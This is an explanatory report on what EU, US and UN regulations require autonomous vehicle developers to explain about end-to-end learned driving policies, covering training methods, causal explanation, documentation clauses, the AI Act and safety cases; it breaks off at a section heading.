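# What regulators require autonomous vehicle developers to explain about learned driving policies

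## Learned driving policies and the kinds of explanation

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, without a supervising driver, within stated conditions. Those conditions, such as road type, weather, speed and time of day, form its operational design domain (ODD). Engineers used to write most of the rules for choosing the system's path. Many developers now train a neural network on driving data instead. This network, called a learned driving policy, maps sensor input to a planned path or to steering, throttle and brake commands. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical parameters that it learns in training, not on rules that engineers wrote.

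Vehicle rules require developers to explain much about these systems. How the policy works and what "explain" means determine whether developers must also give reasons for a single manoeuvre, and whether anyone could.

### Modular and end-to-end systems

The older design divides driving among separate programs. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five: sensing; perception, which finds objects and lanes; prediction, which estimates what other road users will do; planning, which chooses a path; and control, which turns the path into steering and braking. Each passes a readable result to the next. As a pedestrian nears a crossing, the perception module might output a box labelled "pedestrian" 20 metres ahead, the prediction module might output a track across the lane, and the planner might choose a stopping point short of the crossing. If the car fails to stop,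 an engineer can check these outputs for the wrong one. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) calls this the main advantage of the modular pipeline.

The advantage has limits. Perception modules are often neural networks themselves, so a log may show that the module missed the pedestrian without showing why. Kapse also points out that an object detector typically passes on only a box and a class label, losing the rest of the scene, and that an early mistake, such as a misread traffic light, can lead to a wrong path.

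An end-to-end system avoids those interfaces because developers train it as one network, from sensors to planned motion. The idea dates from 1989, when ALVINN, a network with only 29 units between input and output, steered a vehicle using a coarse camera image and a laser range image. Today's systems are far larger and usually have more internal structure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a system as end-to-end when developers optimise the whole mapping for a final driving action or path, even if the system computes lanes, objects or free space along the way.

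In mathematical terms the policy is a conditional probability distribution,

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid o),$$

the probability that the network assigns to action $a$ when it receives observation $o$. The observation holds camera images, perhaps lidar (laser) and radar readings, the car's own speed and the route. The action is a set of control commands or a planned path, and $\theta$ stands for all the network's parameters. No term in the formula corresponds to "pedestrian" or "right of way". If the network represents such things, it does so in patterns of internal activity that arose in training and that nobody labelled.

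### Training by imitation

The basic training method is imitation, also known as behaviour cloning. Engineers collect $N$ pairs of observation and action from expert drivers and adjust $\theta$ to minimise a loss function, commonly the average negative log-likelihood:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i).$$

If the human braked and the network had given braking a probability of 0.9, that moment adds about 0.11 to the sum. With a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.3. Training adjusts the parameters to make the human's actions more probable.

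Real commands are continuous, and developers handle that in different ways. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of Bird's-Eye-View Maps from Cross-View Transformers* (2026), a network learns from an expert in the driving simulator CARLA and outputs four numbers. These define two probability distributions, one for acceleration and one for steering, and the software draws each command at random from its distribution. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's model also predicts a series of points along the path, and the loss term for these points sums the absolute distances between them and the expert's. This is the same likelihood loss, assuming errors follow a Laplace distribution of fixed width.

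In every version, the loss compares the model's actions with the recorded driver's. A recording of a driver who braked contains the images and the braking, but not the driver's reason. A model that reproduces the braking therefore scores equally well whether its output depends on the pedestrian or on the brake lights of the car in front. Guan and colleagues warn that a jointly trained model may take such shortcuts, relying too heavily on the car's own motion or the route signal and too little on the cameras. They add that its failures can be harder to debug than those of a modular system.

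Close imitation of recorded data is also weak evidence of driving ability. When the network drives, its small errors take the car into situations the expert never demonstrated, where the errors can compound, so *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) treats a low loss on held-out recordings as necessary but not sufficient. Developers usually add further training stages. According to *TerraTransfer* (2026), the standard recipe is large-scale imitation of human driving, followed by fine-tuning on selected demonstrations or with reinforcement learning, in which the policy receives rewards and penalties for its actions. The reward function specifies what the designers wanted, but not which features of a scene the trained network uses to obtain the reward.

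### What Tesla and Waymo deploy

Tesla and Waymo both operate learned policies on public roads and have published accounts of them. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for an exemption under EU law, describes the core of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as a neural network that imitates good human driving. Customers had driven more than 10.5 billion kilometres with the system by the time of the filing. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports an explanation by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, that training corrections flow through the whole network from the controls back to the sensor inputs. Because a human must supervise the system throughout, it is a driver assistance system and not an ADS, but its policy raises the same problem of explanation.

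Waymo's cars carry passengers with no one at the wheel. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that the company also trains end to end, but which produces readable objects, attributes and road elements as well as learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers with no fixed human meaning. A separate onboard layer checks each path the model proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that a pure end-to-end network risks "black box failures" because it is hard to understand how such a network reaches a decision. Waymo was criticising its competitors' approach, but the approaches differ less than this criticism suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* stresses that the Waymo and Tesla fleets both run on models trained end to end.

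Waymo's readable outputs partly explain the system's decisions. They show which objects the system had found, and the checking layer can in principle show which limit a rejected path would have broken. But the part of the model that generates paths also receives the embeddings, so an engineer reading the list of objects sees only some of what went into the decision and can't tell how much each object counted.

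### Four things called explaining

People use "explain" for four tasks. A developer can describe the system's design, including its sensors, its training data and the limits of its operational design domain (ODD). It can argue that the system is safe, and a structured argument of this kind is called a safety case. It can record what happened on a given drive. Or it can state why the system made a specific decision.

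The Tesla filing shows how much these kinds of explanation can differ. Tesla asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases, to suit the surrounding traffic. To support the request, it took 708 random European driving samples in which the system had exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove at or below the median speed of the traffic around it. Suppose an inspector picks one of the 708 samples and asks why the car was speeding there. Tesla can describe the design (eight cameras and a network that learned from human driving), argue from its collision rates that the behaviour is safe, and produce the record showing the car's speed, the detected limit and the speeds of nearby vehicles.

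Three explanations would still be possible. The car may have matched the speed of nearby vehicles. It may have copied how humans drive on similar-looking roads, in which case it would have gone just as fast with no one around. Or the speed limit may not have influenced the planned speed, even though the software had detected it. A regulator might accept the system based on its design, safety argument and record, but the inspector still wouldn't know which explanation was correct.

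### Causal questions and faithful answers

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and the speeding car fits all of them.

- Association: what goes with what? Does the car's speed rise and fall with that of its neighbours? In symbols, this is $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of $y$ among cases where we observe $x$.
- Intervention: what happens if we change something? If engineers slow the neighbouring cars in a simulator, does the car slow down too? Pearl writes this $P(y \mid do(x))$, where $do(x)$ means that someone sets $x$ instead of merely observing it.
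- Counterfactual: what would have happened otherwise? In this sample, on this road, would the car have kept to the limit if its neighbours had?

Answers at one level generally do not settle questions at the next. Tesla's 98% figure measures an association, but the company concludes from it in the filing that the system adjusts its speed to match the flow of traffic, which is a causal claim. A network that responded only to road width would show the same association with the speed of nearby cars, because traffic moves fast on wide, straight roads. Tesla is more careful about its comparisons across the fleet. Because drivers choose when to switch the system on, it asks readers to treat those comparisons as "observational associations" and not as causal estimates.

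"Why did it do that?" is usually a question at the counterfactual level. Software has an advantage over a human driver here, because a developer who has kept the exact inputs and the exact version of the network can change one input and run it again. Researchers can also intervene inside the network. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, suppressed individual internal components of driving models and measured how the models' driving scores changed. It is harder to say whether a crash would have happened anyway, because other road users would have reacted to a different manoeuvre. Waymo notes that in a plain replay of recorded data, the surrounding traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions".

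An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what determined the output, and plausible if it sounds right to a person. For example, "The car kept pace with traffic" is a plausible explanation for speeding, whether or not it is true.

Tests of explanations often measure plausibility. In *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) built a network that takes a dashboard camera image and outputs actions from a list of four and reasons from a list of 21, for example "stop" and "traffic light". They observe that even very accurate networks may decide on the wrong grounds, and they propose a score that gives credit only when both action and reason match the dataset's labels. A network that stopped because of the brake lights ahead but gave "traffic light" as its reason would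 still get full credit if the labels listed the light. The part of their network that produces reasons also takes the chosen action as an input, so the reason comes after the decision and cannot have caused it. Testing faithfulness would require changing the light in the image and checking whether the network still stopped. The same doubt applies to reasoning traces, the text that some driving models produce alongside their planned motion. Guan and colleagues list a mismatch between explanation and action among the risks of such models.

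### Approval, self-certification and the bodies that write the rules

The legal system determines when a developer has to explain anything, and to whom. In the EU, which uses type approval, an authority assesses a vehicle type against technical rules and gives permission before sale. In the US, which uses self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle complies and the regulator checks afterwards. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW drew this contrast when it approved Tesla's system for use in the Netherlands.

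That approval took more than 18 months. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, its staff carried out over 1,000 test runs, spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, and checked whether Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate. Tesla must now report monthly instead of yearly. These tests and reports are evidence of how the system behaves over many drives. RDW keeps manufacturers' commercially sensitive information confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how closely it examined the network.

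In the United States, manufacturers must certify that each vehicle meets the applicable safety standards (OpenJurist, *49 USC 30115*). They may not issue a certificate if, exercising reasonable care, they have reason to know that it is false or misleading in a material respect. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not certify vehicles or issue approvals, but it has run compliance tests since 1968. Its binding Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards each set a minimum threshold of performance (NHTSA, 2020). A manufacturer can therefore sell a vehicle that meets these standards without first explaining the vehicle's driving policy to a federal authority.

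Many of the technical rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), which meets under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The forum administers three treaties, two of which concern new vehicles, as set out in UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019). Under the 1958 treaty, the forum writes UN Regulations, and a country that applies one must also accept the approvals that other participating countries grant under it. The EU is a party to this treaty, but the United States is not. Tesla seeks its exemption from one of these regulations, UN Regulation 171 on driver control assistance systems.

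The United States did join the second treaty, the United Nations' *Agreement Concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998), which has been in force since August 2000. Global technical regulations under that treaty do not bind manufacturers until a country writes them into its own law, and the treaty's preamble affirms the right of national and regional authorities to keep their own technical regulations.

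The European Commission proposes EU vehicle legislation and adopts the detailed rules that implement it. Manufacturers must follow both, along with the many UN Regulations that EU law makes compulsory. The Commission also handles requests to extend a national approval to the whole Union, and the member states vote on them. They may vote on Tesla's system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, on 15 December 2026, according to the European Transport Safety Council's briefing *Q&A* (2026).

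The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies. It has no public authority, and its standards are voluntary. Developers are not legally required to follow a standard unless a statute, regulation or contract makes it compulsory, but an approval authority or court may still use it as a measure of good engineering practice.

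## What a manufacturer must explain to obtain EU approval

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles. Because the driving systems are complex, the European Commission requires manufacturers to document why their system is free of unreasonable risk, in addition to meeting performance requirements and passing tests. Most of this duty is in Part 2 of Annex III, where several clauses require an explanation. The wording suits a system built from separate components, so the developer of an end-to-end system has to work out what each clause means for a single trained network.

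### Which vehicles the regulation covers

The regulation covers passenger and goods vehicles in three uses: driving within a predefined area, as a robotaxi does; driving a fixed route between two hubs; and automated valet parking, in which the car parks itself. It does not cover systems that need a supervising driver, such as Tesla's.

Since 2022 manufacturers have been able to sell such vehicles under a small-series scheme, which allows at most 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year in the Union. Two acts of 2026 allowed unlimited production for valet parking only. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added Annex V, which sets technical requirements for this use. The regulation has been in force since 24 March, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). The car may not exceed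 30 km/h, and it must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), published on 2 June, then added valet parking to the list of systems that manufacturers may fit to vehicles produced in unlimited series. Robotaxis and hub-to-hub trucks are still subject to the small-series limit.

The March amendment also extended the rules on the safety management system, the audited processes a manufacturer uses to manage safety over the life of the ADS. The rules previously covered suppliers, and now cover every organisation that helps to develop, make or deploy the ADS. The amendment did not change the documentation clauses discussed below.

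### Three sets of documents

The manufacturer must prepare its documents in three parts.

- The information document accompanies the application and briefly covers a fixed list of items, from sensors to software architecture. It becomes part of the type approval.
- The formal documentation package goes to the approval authority, which uses it as the reference for its tests. The authority must keep it available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends.
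- The confidential material, which includes the hazard analysis and its data, stays with the manufacturer. Inspectors can examine it, for example at the company's engineering site, and the manufacturer must keep it for ten years after production ends.

An authority may therefore see the most detailed evidence about a learned policy without holding a copy of that evidence. Neither ten-year duty mentions the network's parameters or its training data. As worded, the two duties would let a manufacturer keep its hazard analysis but delete the trained network, and nobody could then run that network again.

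### Control strategies and functions

Point 3.1 requires the manufacturer to explain the functions of the ADS, "including the control strategies". The regulation defines a control strategy as a way of keeping the vehicle safe in response to particular conditions, such as bad weather, an imminent collision or the edge of the ODD. Control strategies include reducing the top speed and performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a safe stop.

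The developer of a modular system can take these strategies from its design documents. It might state, for example, that the planner caps the speed at 60 km/h in heavy rain. In an end-to-end system, the same strategy may exist only as a pattern in how the network drives. Its developer could submit the speeds it measured in dry and wet weather, along with any limits that ordinary code outside the network enforces. Both answers fit the definition, which links conditions to responses without specifying the mechanism.

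Point 3.3 also requires an explanation of the "methods used to perform the dynamic driving tasks". *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona et al., 2024), voluntary guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, advises manufacturers to describe the functions "on a high level", including how they analyse data, handle contradictory information and make decisions. A modular developer might explain that the planner prioritises lidar data over camera data when the two conflict about an obstacle. An end-to-end developer can reply that the network receives both signals and that training determined how it weighs them. This is true but tells an inspector very little, and the guidance does not specify how much detail is enough.

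Inspectors can at least check such descriptions against the car. Test results must match the manufacturer's account of the system, including its control strategies. If the manufacturer has written that the car slows to a certain speed in heavy rain, inspectors can measure its speed on a wet track. They can therefore find errors in a purely behavioural explanation, but only in the conditions they choose to test.

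The manufacturer must also supply a diagram of the system's units and the signals between them, covering perception and decision-making. A "unit" is the smallest division of the system that the assessment considers, and it is treated as a single entity, so a developer could declare the whole network to be one unit. The regulation also accepts diagrams that show several functions as separate blocks, "for clarity and ease of explanation", when a single unit performs them all. The developer of an end-to-end system could thus draw an arrow from a perception block to a decision block even if the network has no such boundary. The authority checks the safety concept by simulating faults in individual units. If one unit contains most of the driving task, these tests do not examine the steps inside it.

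### Every input variable

Point 3.3.1 is the hardest clause for an end-to-end developer to satisfy. It requires the manufacturer to list all input and sensed variables, define the working range of each, and describe "how each variable affects the ADS behaviour".

For a simple hand-written controller this is easy. Suppose the software sets the car's acceleration $a$ by the rule

$$a = k_1(d - d_0) + k_2\,\Delta v,$$

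where $d$ is the distance to the car in front, $d_0$ is the desired distance, and $\Delta v$ is the speed of the car in front minus the car's own speed. Each extra metre of distance raises the acceleration by $k_1$, whatever the other values are. The developer can write one line per variable. A real modular planner is more complicated, but its inputs are still named quantities, such as a pedestrian's position or the colour of a traffic light, and engineers can describe what the planner does with them. They have much less to offer about a neural perception module, whose inputs are pixels.

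In an end-to-end system the whole path from pixels to planned motion has this problem. If eight cameras each deliver 1,280 by 960 pixels with three colour values, the network receives about 29.5 million numbers at each moment. Their working range is trivial: 0 to 255 in a common image format. Their effect is another matter. If $f_\theta(o)$ is the acceleration that the network plans for observation $o$, the local effect of pixel value $o_j$ is the partial derivative

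$$\frac{\partial f_\theta(o)}{\partial o_j}.$$

In the hand-written rule, the derivatives are the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$. In a neural network, the derivative with respect to one pixel generally depends on all the other pixels. Turning a patch of the image red may stop the car if the patch shows a traffic light but change nothing if it shows a shop sign. So no general statement about how that patch affects the car's speed would be true, and a table of 29.5 million derivatives would describe the network's response at only one moment.

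The developer therefore needs a coarser definition of a variable, and could treat each sensor as one. The guidance by Ciuffo and colleagues offers some support for this, since it advises manufacturers to describe each sensor's signal, range of validity and role in the ADS. The list of variables would then contain eight cameras, the car's own speed and the route. To find out how a camera affects behaviour, the developer could blank out its image in simulated drives and measure how the planned path changes. This would produce a causal finding, but a crude one, because the front camera affects braking in almost any car that drives by camera.

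Alternatively, the developer could treat features of the scene as variables, such as the distance to a pedestrian, the colour of a light or the intensity of rain. It would set one feature in a simulator or on a test track, hold the others fixed and record the response. Across many scenes this gives an estimate of

$$E[a \mid do(x = v)],$$

the average acceleration when testers set feature $x$ to the value $v$. An inspector would find this far more useful than a list of cameras. But the network receives no variable called "distance to pedestrian", so the list would name things that are not, strictly, inputs. Averages can also hide dangerous combinations. A network that brakes for pedestrians by day and misses some of them at night could still show a reassuring average. Testing every combination is out of the question, because ten features with only five values each already produce almost ten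 million.

Point 3.3.1 concerns how the system's inputs relate to the vehicle's behavior and does not require an account of the network's internals. The word "affects" is causal, so a correlation in driving records, like Tesla's comparison of its cars' speeds with those of surrounding traffic, would not be a proper answer. The developer has to change inputs and observe the result.

Official guidance does not define what counts as a variable. The 2024 document repeats the clause without interpreting it, and a later addendum on testing, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), does not address it. One national authority could therefore accept a list of sensors while another required experiments with scene features.

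### How the logic came about

Point 3.5.2 requires the manufacturer to explain the outline of the software architecture and identify the design methods and tools used. The manufacturer must also give evidence of how its developers arrived at the "realisation of the ADS logic".

A modular developer would submit written requirements, the code that implements each one, and test records that connect the two. In an end-to-end system, the logic comes from training. The developer could describe how it selected driving data, the network's layers, the loss and reward functions, and the tests a new version had to pass before release. These records would meet the clause's wording without having to state what the logic is, because the clause concerns how the developers arrived at it.

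An inspector can look for the code that carries out a written requirement, such as "yield to pedestrians at crossings". A training record shows that the data contained many drivers who yielded and that the network yielded in tests, but not what in the image makes the network yield.

In the guidance, Ciuffo and colleagues also expect manufacturers to describe routines that check inputs, outputs and processes, and that can "identify and localise abnormal situations". This expectation suits modular software better. A separate layer that rejects unsafe paths, like the one in Waymo's cars, can identify an abnormal output from a learned policy, but it can't localise the cause within the network.

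### Decision-making in the hazard analysis

The manufacturer must support its documents with an analysis of how the ADS will avoid or mitigate hazards. Point 3.5.5.3(v) requires this analysis to cover the "decision making process" behind the driving task, including emergency manoeuvres, interaction with other road users and compliance with national traffic rules.

The regulation calls for analysis both from possible hazards to the design and from the design to possible hazards. It suggests several established methods, including fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an unwanted event and work down to its possible causes. If the event is "the car does not brake for a pedestrian", the developer of a modular system can draw branches for a missed detection, a wrongly predicted track and a planner that gave the pedestrian too little weight. The developer can then estimate how often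 each failure occurs and add a safeguard.

An end-to-end developer's fault tree has fewer branches. Under the unwanted event, the developer can list a blocked camera, a computer fault and "the network planned the wrong path". The developer can divide the last branch by circumstance, such as darkness, unusual clothing or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and collect more training data for each, but usually cannot divide it by internal cause. The regulation also suggests system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). This method fits such a system better because it starts with unsafe control actions, such as braking too late or not at all, and these are visible from outside the network.

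This clause comes closest to requiring an explanation of the system's internals, because a strict inspector could argue that analysing a decision-making "process" takes more than knowing what it produces. However, the clause lists subjects for a hazard analysis. A developer can cover decision-making by examining which wrong decisions are possible, when they occur and what limits the harm, and nothing in the regulation clearly requires more.

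### Systems that keep learning

Among the documentation clauses, only point 3.3 refers to machine learning. It requires a manufacturer that uses "continuous learning algorithms" to document the data processing.

This clause has little effect on the usual way of building a driving policy, whether modular or end-to-end. Developers typically train a network at a data centre, fix its parameters and install the same copy in every car, so the network does not learn while the car drives. Recordings from the fleet may help to train the next version, and that cycle could be called continuous learning, but the regulation does not define the term. If it covers only learning while driving, a developer has no duty under this clause, even if its entire driving policy comes from training data. If it also covers retraining between versions, the developer would have to describe how it collects, filters and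 uses the data, but not what the network learned from them.

### What the assessor checks

The safety concept describes the measures that keep the vehicle safe, with or without a fault. The authority makes spot checks, rather than verifying all the evidence, to see whether the manufacturer's argument for this concept is "understandable and logical" and whether the functions of the ADS put the concept into practice. It also checks that the manufacturer has robust validation plans and has carried them out.

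The argument must be "understandable and logical", but the network itself can remain opaque. A developer could argue that its network caused no collisions in a million varied simulated encounters, that a separate program blocks paths that come too close to a person, and that the car stops if either the network or the program fails. An inspector can follow every step without knowing how the network recognises a person. In their addendum, Ciuffo and colleagues similarly say that the authority evaluates whether the evidence is correct and complete by examining the coverage, suitability and robustness of the tests, sampling the evidence and running its own tests.

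Those tests also concern behaviour. For example, if another vehicle cuts in while the ADS is closing on it at 50 km/h, the ADS must avoid a collision whenever more than 1.41 seconds remain before impact, provided that the other vehicle was visible for long enough beforehand and the passengers are wearing seat belts. The same criteria apply to modular and end-to-end systems.

Understanding how a driving policy works internally would be most valuable for untested conditions. The regulation requires the manufacturer to demonstrate that the vehicle remains under safe control in these conditions too, if they can occur within the ODD. Engineers can often calculate how a written braking rule will behave at speeds between two tested ones, but for a learned policy they have to assume that the network behaves smoothly between test points. This assumption can fail because neural networks sometimes react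 sharply to small changes in an image. Denser testing reduces this risk but does not remove it.

The assessors who judge the evidence must have the technical knowledge for the task. They must be able to audit against ISO 26262, which covers functional safety, and ISO/PAS 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault. The regulation does not name any qualification in machine learning.

### One death in ten million hours

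A manufacturer must set its own criteria for an acceptable level of risk. A footnote to Annex II of the regulation gives an indicative figure of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Ciuffo and colleagues stress that this is "merely one example". Manufacturers may use other measures, such as injuries or collisions, and may derive a threshold from a comparable service, which for a robotaxi would be a taxi with a human driver.

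A rate of this kind allows a developer to argue for safety from outcomes alone. It does not need to know why the network brakes, only how often people die when it drives. The difficulty is the amount of evidence. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below $10^{-7}$, a developer without a single death needs

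$$T = \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-7}} \approx 30 \text{ million hours}.$$

A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would take about five and a half years to accumulate 30 million hours. Any significant change to the network during that time would raise doubts about whether the earlier hours still counted.

The guidance therefore describes less direct methods. A developer can run the system through simulated scenarios and weight each result by how often the scenario occurs in traffic. The developer can also run one software version against complete recordings of earlier drives and estimate how many collisions would have happened. Both methods treat the policy as a black box and depend on how faithful the simulation is.

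A third method divides the risk into parts that are easier to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a situation which would be fatal without the right response arises once in 1,000 hours. The learned policy fails in one such situation out of 100, and a separate emergency system also fails in one out of 100. If the failures are independent, the fatality rate is

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-7}$$

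per hour. The developer can measure each factor with far less driving than the product would need. But if fog blinds both systems at once, the failures are not independent and the true rate could be up to 100 times higher. Ciuffo and colleagues accept this method only if the manufacturer can establish a degree of independence from the system's architecture. Structure then matters even to a purely statistical argument, and a single network with no separate safeguard gains nothing from the calculation.

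Besides meeting the overall target, the manufacturer must show for each safety-relevant scenario that the automated driving system (ADS) does not increase risk compared with a manually driven vehicle. A system that prevented many motorway deaths but was worse than human drivers at noticing cyclists would not comply. The developer would have to find and fix that weakness, but it could demonstrate the improvement with new test results without explaining what had changed inside the network.

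### How far the AI Act reaches vehicles

The EU also has a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024, which places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Very few of those duties apply directly to vehicles. Section B of the Act's Annex I lists product laws that the EU wanted to keep largely separate from the Act, including the two regulations that govern vehicle approval. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems in products covered by those laws from most of the Act.

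The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cobalt. According to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provisions that now apply to Section B products are Article 6(1), on classification, Article 60a, and Articles 102 to 112. Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments, apply only where product law has incorporated the Act's high-risk requirements.

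Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with AI, doesn't apply to a robotaxi's driving. A pedestrian injured by a robotaxi can't use it to obtain the reasons for the car's manoeuvre. The article would be a poor fit even if it did apply. The version adopted in 2024 covers cases where an organisation uses a system listed in Annex III of the Act, such as one for recruitment or credit scoring, to make a decision about a person. It excludes the annex's entry on critical infrastructure, the one that mentions road traffic.

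The AI Act can still influence vehicle rules indirectly. Article 109, published on the European Commission's *Article 109* page, requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts implementing rules on AI safety components in vehicles. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* gives a parallel clause for the EU's main vehicle approval law. The high-risk requirements include technical documentation, automatic logging and enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output. The Commission could use them to require manufacturers to explain learned policies, but the wording lets it decide how much to adopt. It used the same rule-making power for the March 2026 amendment on valet parking, whose recitals do not mention the AI Act.

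## The safety case required by the 2026 UN regulations

WP.29 adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 on 24 June 2026. Both require a safety case and make the manufacturer's safety argument central to the assessment, whereas the EU rules treat that argument as one document among many.

In March 2026, Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told WP.29 that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the safety management system and monitoring on the road than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), an entry in GlobalAutoRegs' online registry of vehicle rule-making, includes the session report. A developer therefore cannot win approval for a learned policy just by passing a fixed series of tests. It has to explain and defend why the policy is safe enough.

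### Two texts under two treaties

The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) share a technical foundation. According to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law-firm briefing from Inside Global Tech, both cover systems from Level 3 upwards. A Level 3 system drives itself in some situations, such as on a motorway, but can require a person to take over. Neither text covers driver assistance systems, such as Tesla's supervised system.

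Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 treaty, and the June vote did not bring it into force. The UN Secretary-General received the text on 28 July and informed the treaty's parties in a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The regulation fails if more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months of that notice. Otherwise it takes effect when the period ends, around 30 January 2027. It will not apply in a country that objects or gives notice that it does not intend to apply it from that date.

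A manufacturer will need approval from only one national authority, because the other participating countries must accept it. That authority's reading of the safety case can therefore decide whether a car drives in dozens of countries. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that, during the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the provisions on the competence of authorities also covered those that only receive an approval. The United Kingdom answered that they covered only the authority that grants it.

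GTR No. 26 falls under the 1998 treaty, to which the United States belongs, but the GTR does not bind manufacturers by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that after adoption, each party is expected to begin a national process for incorporating all or part of the GTR, and a party that finds it cannot do so gives written notice of the reason. Amendments in June removed a mention of the approval authority from one of the GTR's paragraphs on assessment, presumably because a country with self-certification has no such authority.

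### The careful driver as a benchmark

Both texts require an ADS to be free of unreasonable risk. Regulation 185 also requires, as a general concept, that the ADS be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on Britain's own safety principles for self-driving vehicles, quotes this standard from the draft. The British government considers it higher than the standard of an average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

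The phrase leaves open what a manufacturer should measure. In workshops that the department commissioned, members of the public described careful driving in terms of behaviour, and rarely in terms of statistics or outcomes. A manufacturer could take the same approach and show that its car gives cyclists enough room, or it could compare the car's collision rate with that of a suitable group of human drivers. Neither method shows why the car behaves as it does. A careful person slows down near a school because children may run out, whereas a network might slow down because of the road markings. Such a network could pass either test and still fail to slow down near a school without those markings.

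The draft GTR that NHTSA published in January 2026 also contained absolute duties. One clause provided that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions", and another required the system to comply with traffic rules. Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), in comments to NHTSA on behalf of carmakers and technology companies, objected that no driving system can meet the collision clause, because sensors can be blocked, road users are unpredictable and physics limits braking. It asked the agency to base any US version on unreasonable risk instead. In any case, to show that its car did not cause a collision, a manufacturer has to compare what the car did with what would have happened if it had driven differently.

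### Claims, arguments and traceability

A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false, such as "the car stops for pedestrians at crossings". Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as a test result, an analysis or a record of driving. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, and it is easy to leave out. A thousand successful stops at crossings in dry weather support the claim only if the manufacturer can explain why wet weather makes no difference, or limits the claim to dry weather.

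Engineers arrange a safety case's claims in a tree. The top claim covers the whole system, each level below divides it into narrower claims, and the lowest claims rest on evidence. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) says this format is useful because its hierarchy and modularity let people manage a very complex argument in parts. It also proposes building the argument during design instead of afterwards. This suits a learned policy, because a developer who knows early which claims need support can collect the training data and tests to match.

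Definitions affect how many claims the safety case must support. In May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether an automated driving system would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but changing the definition would extend every claim about road users to animals.

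Traceability means that a reader can follow each claim down to its evidence and each piece of evidence up to the claims that depend on it. If engineers rewrite the braking rule of a modular system, they can look up which claims cite tests of that rule and repeat those tests. Retraining an end-to-end network, however, may change all of its parameters at once. The network might respond better to cyclists but worse to traffic lights, and no document can rule this out in advance. Each test result comes from one version of the network, so a developer that releases a new version must either repeat the tests or argue that the old results still hold. That argument requires some knowledge of what the retraining changed.

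A well-structured safety case can still rest on poor evidence. Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way to draw safety cases, shows how an argument fits together, but *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that it gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good or sufficient. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) therefore works from the bottom up and judges how much the evidence supports each claim.

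### What an authority examines

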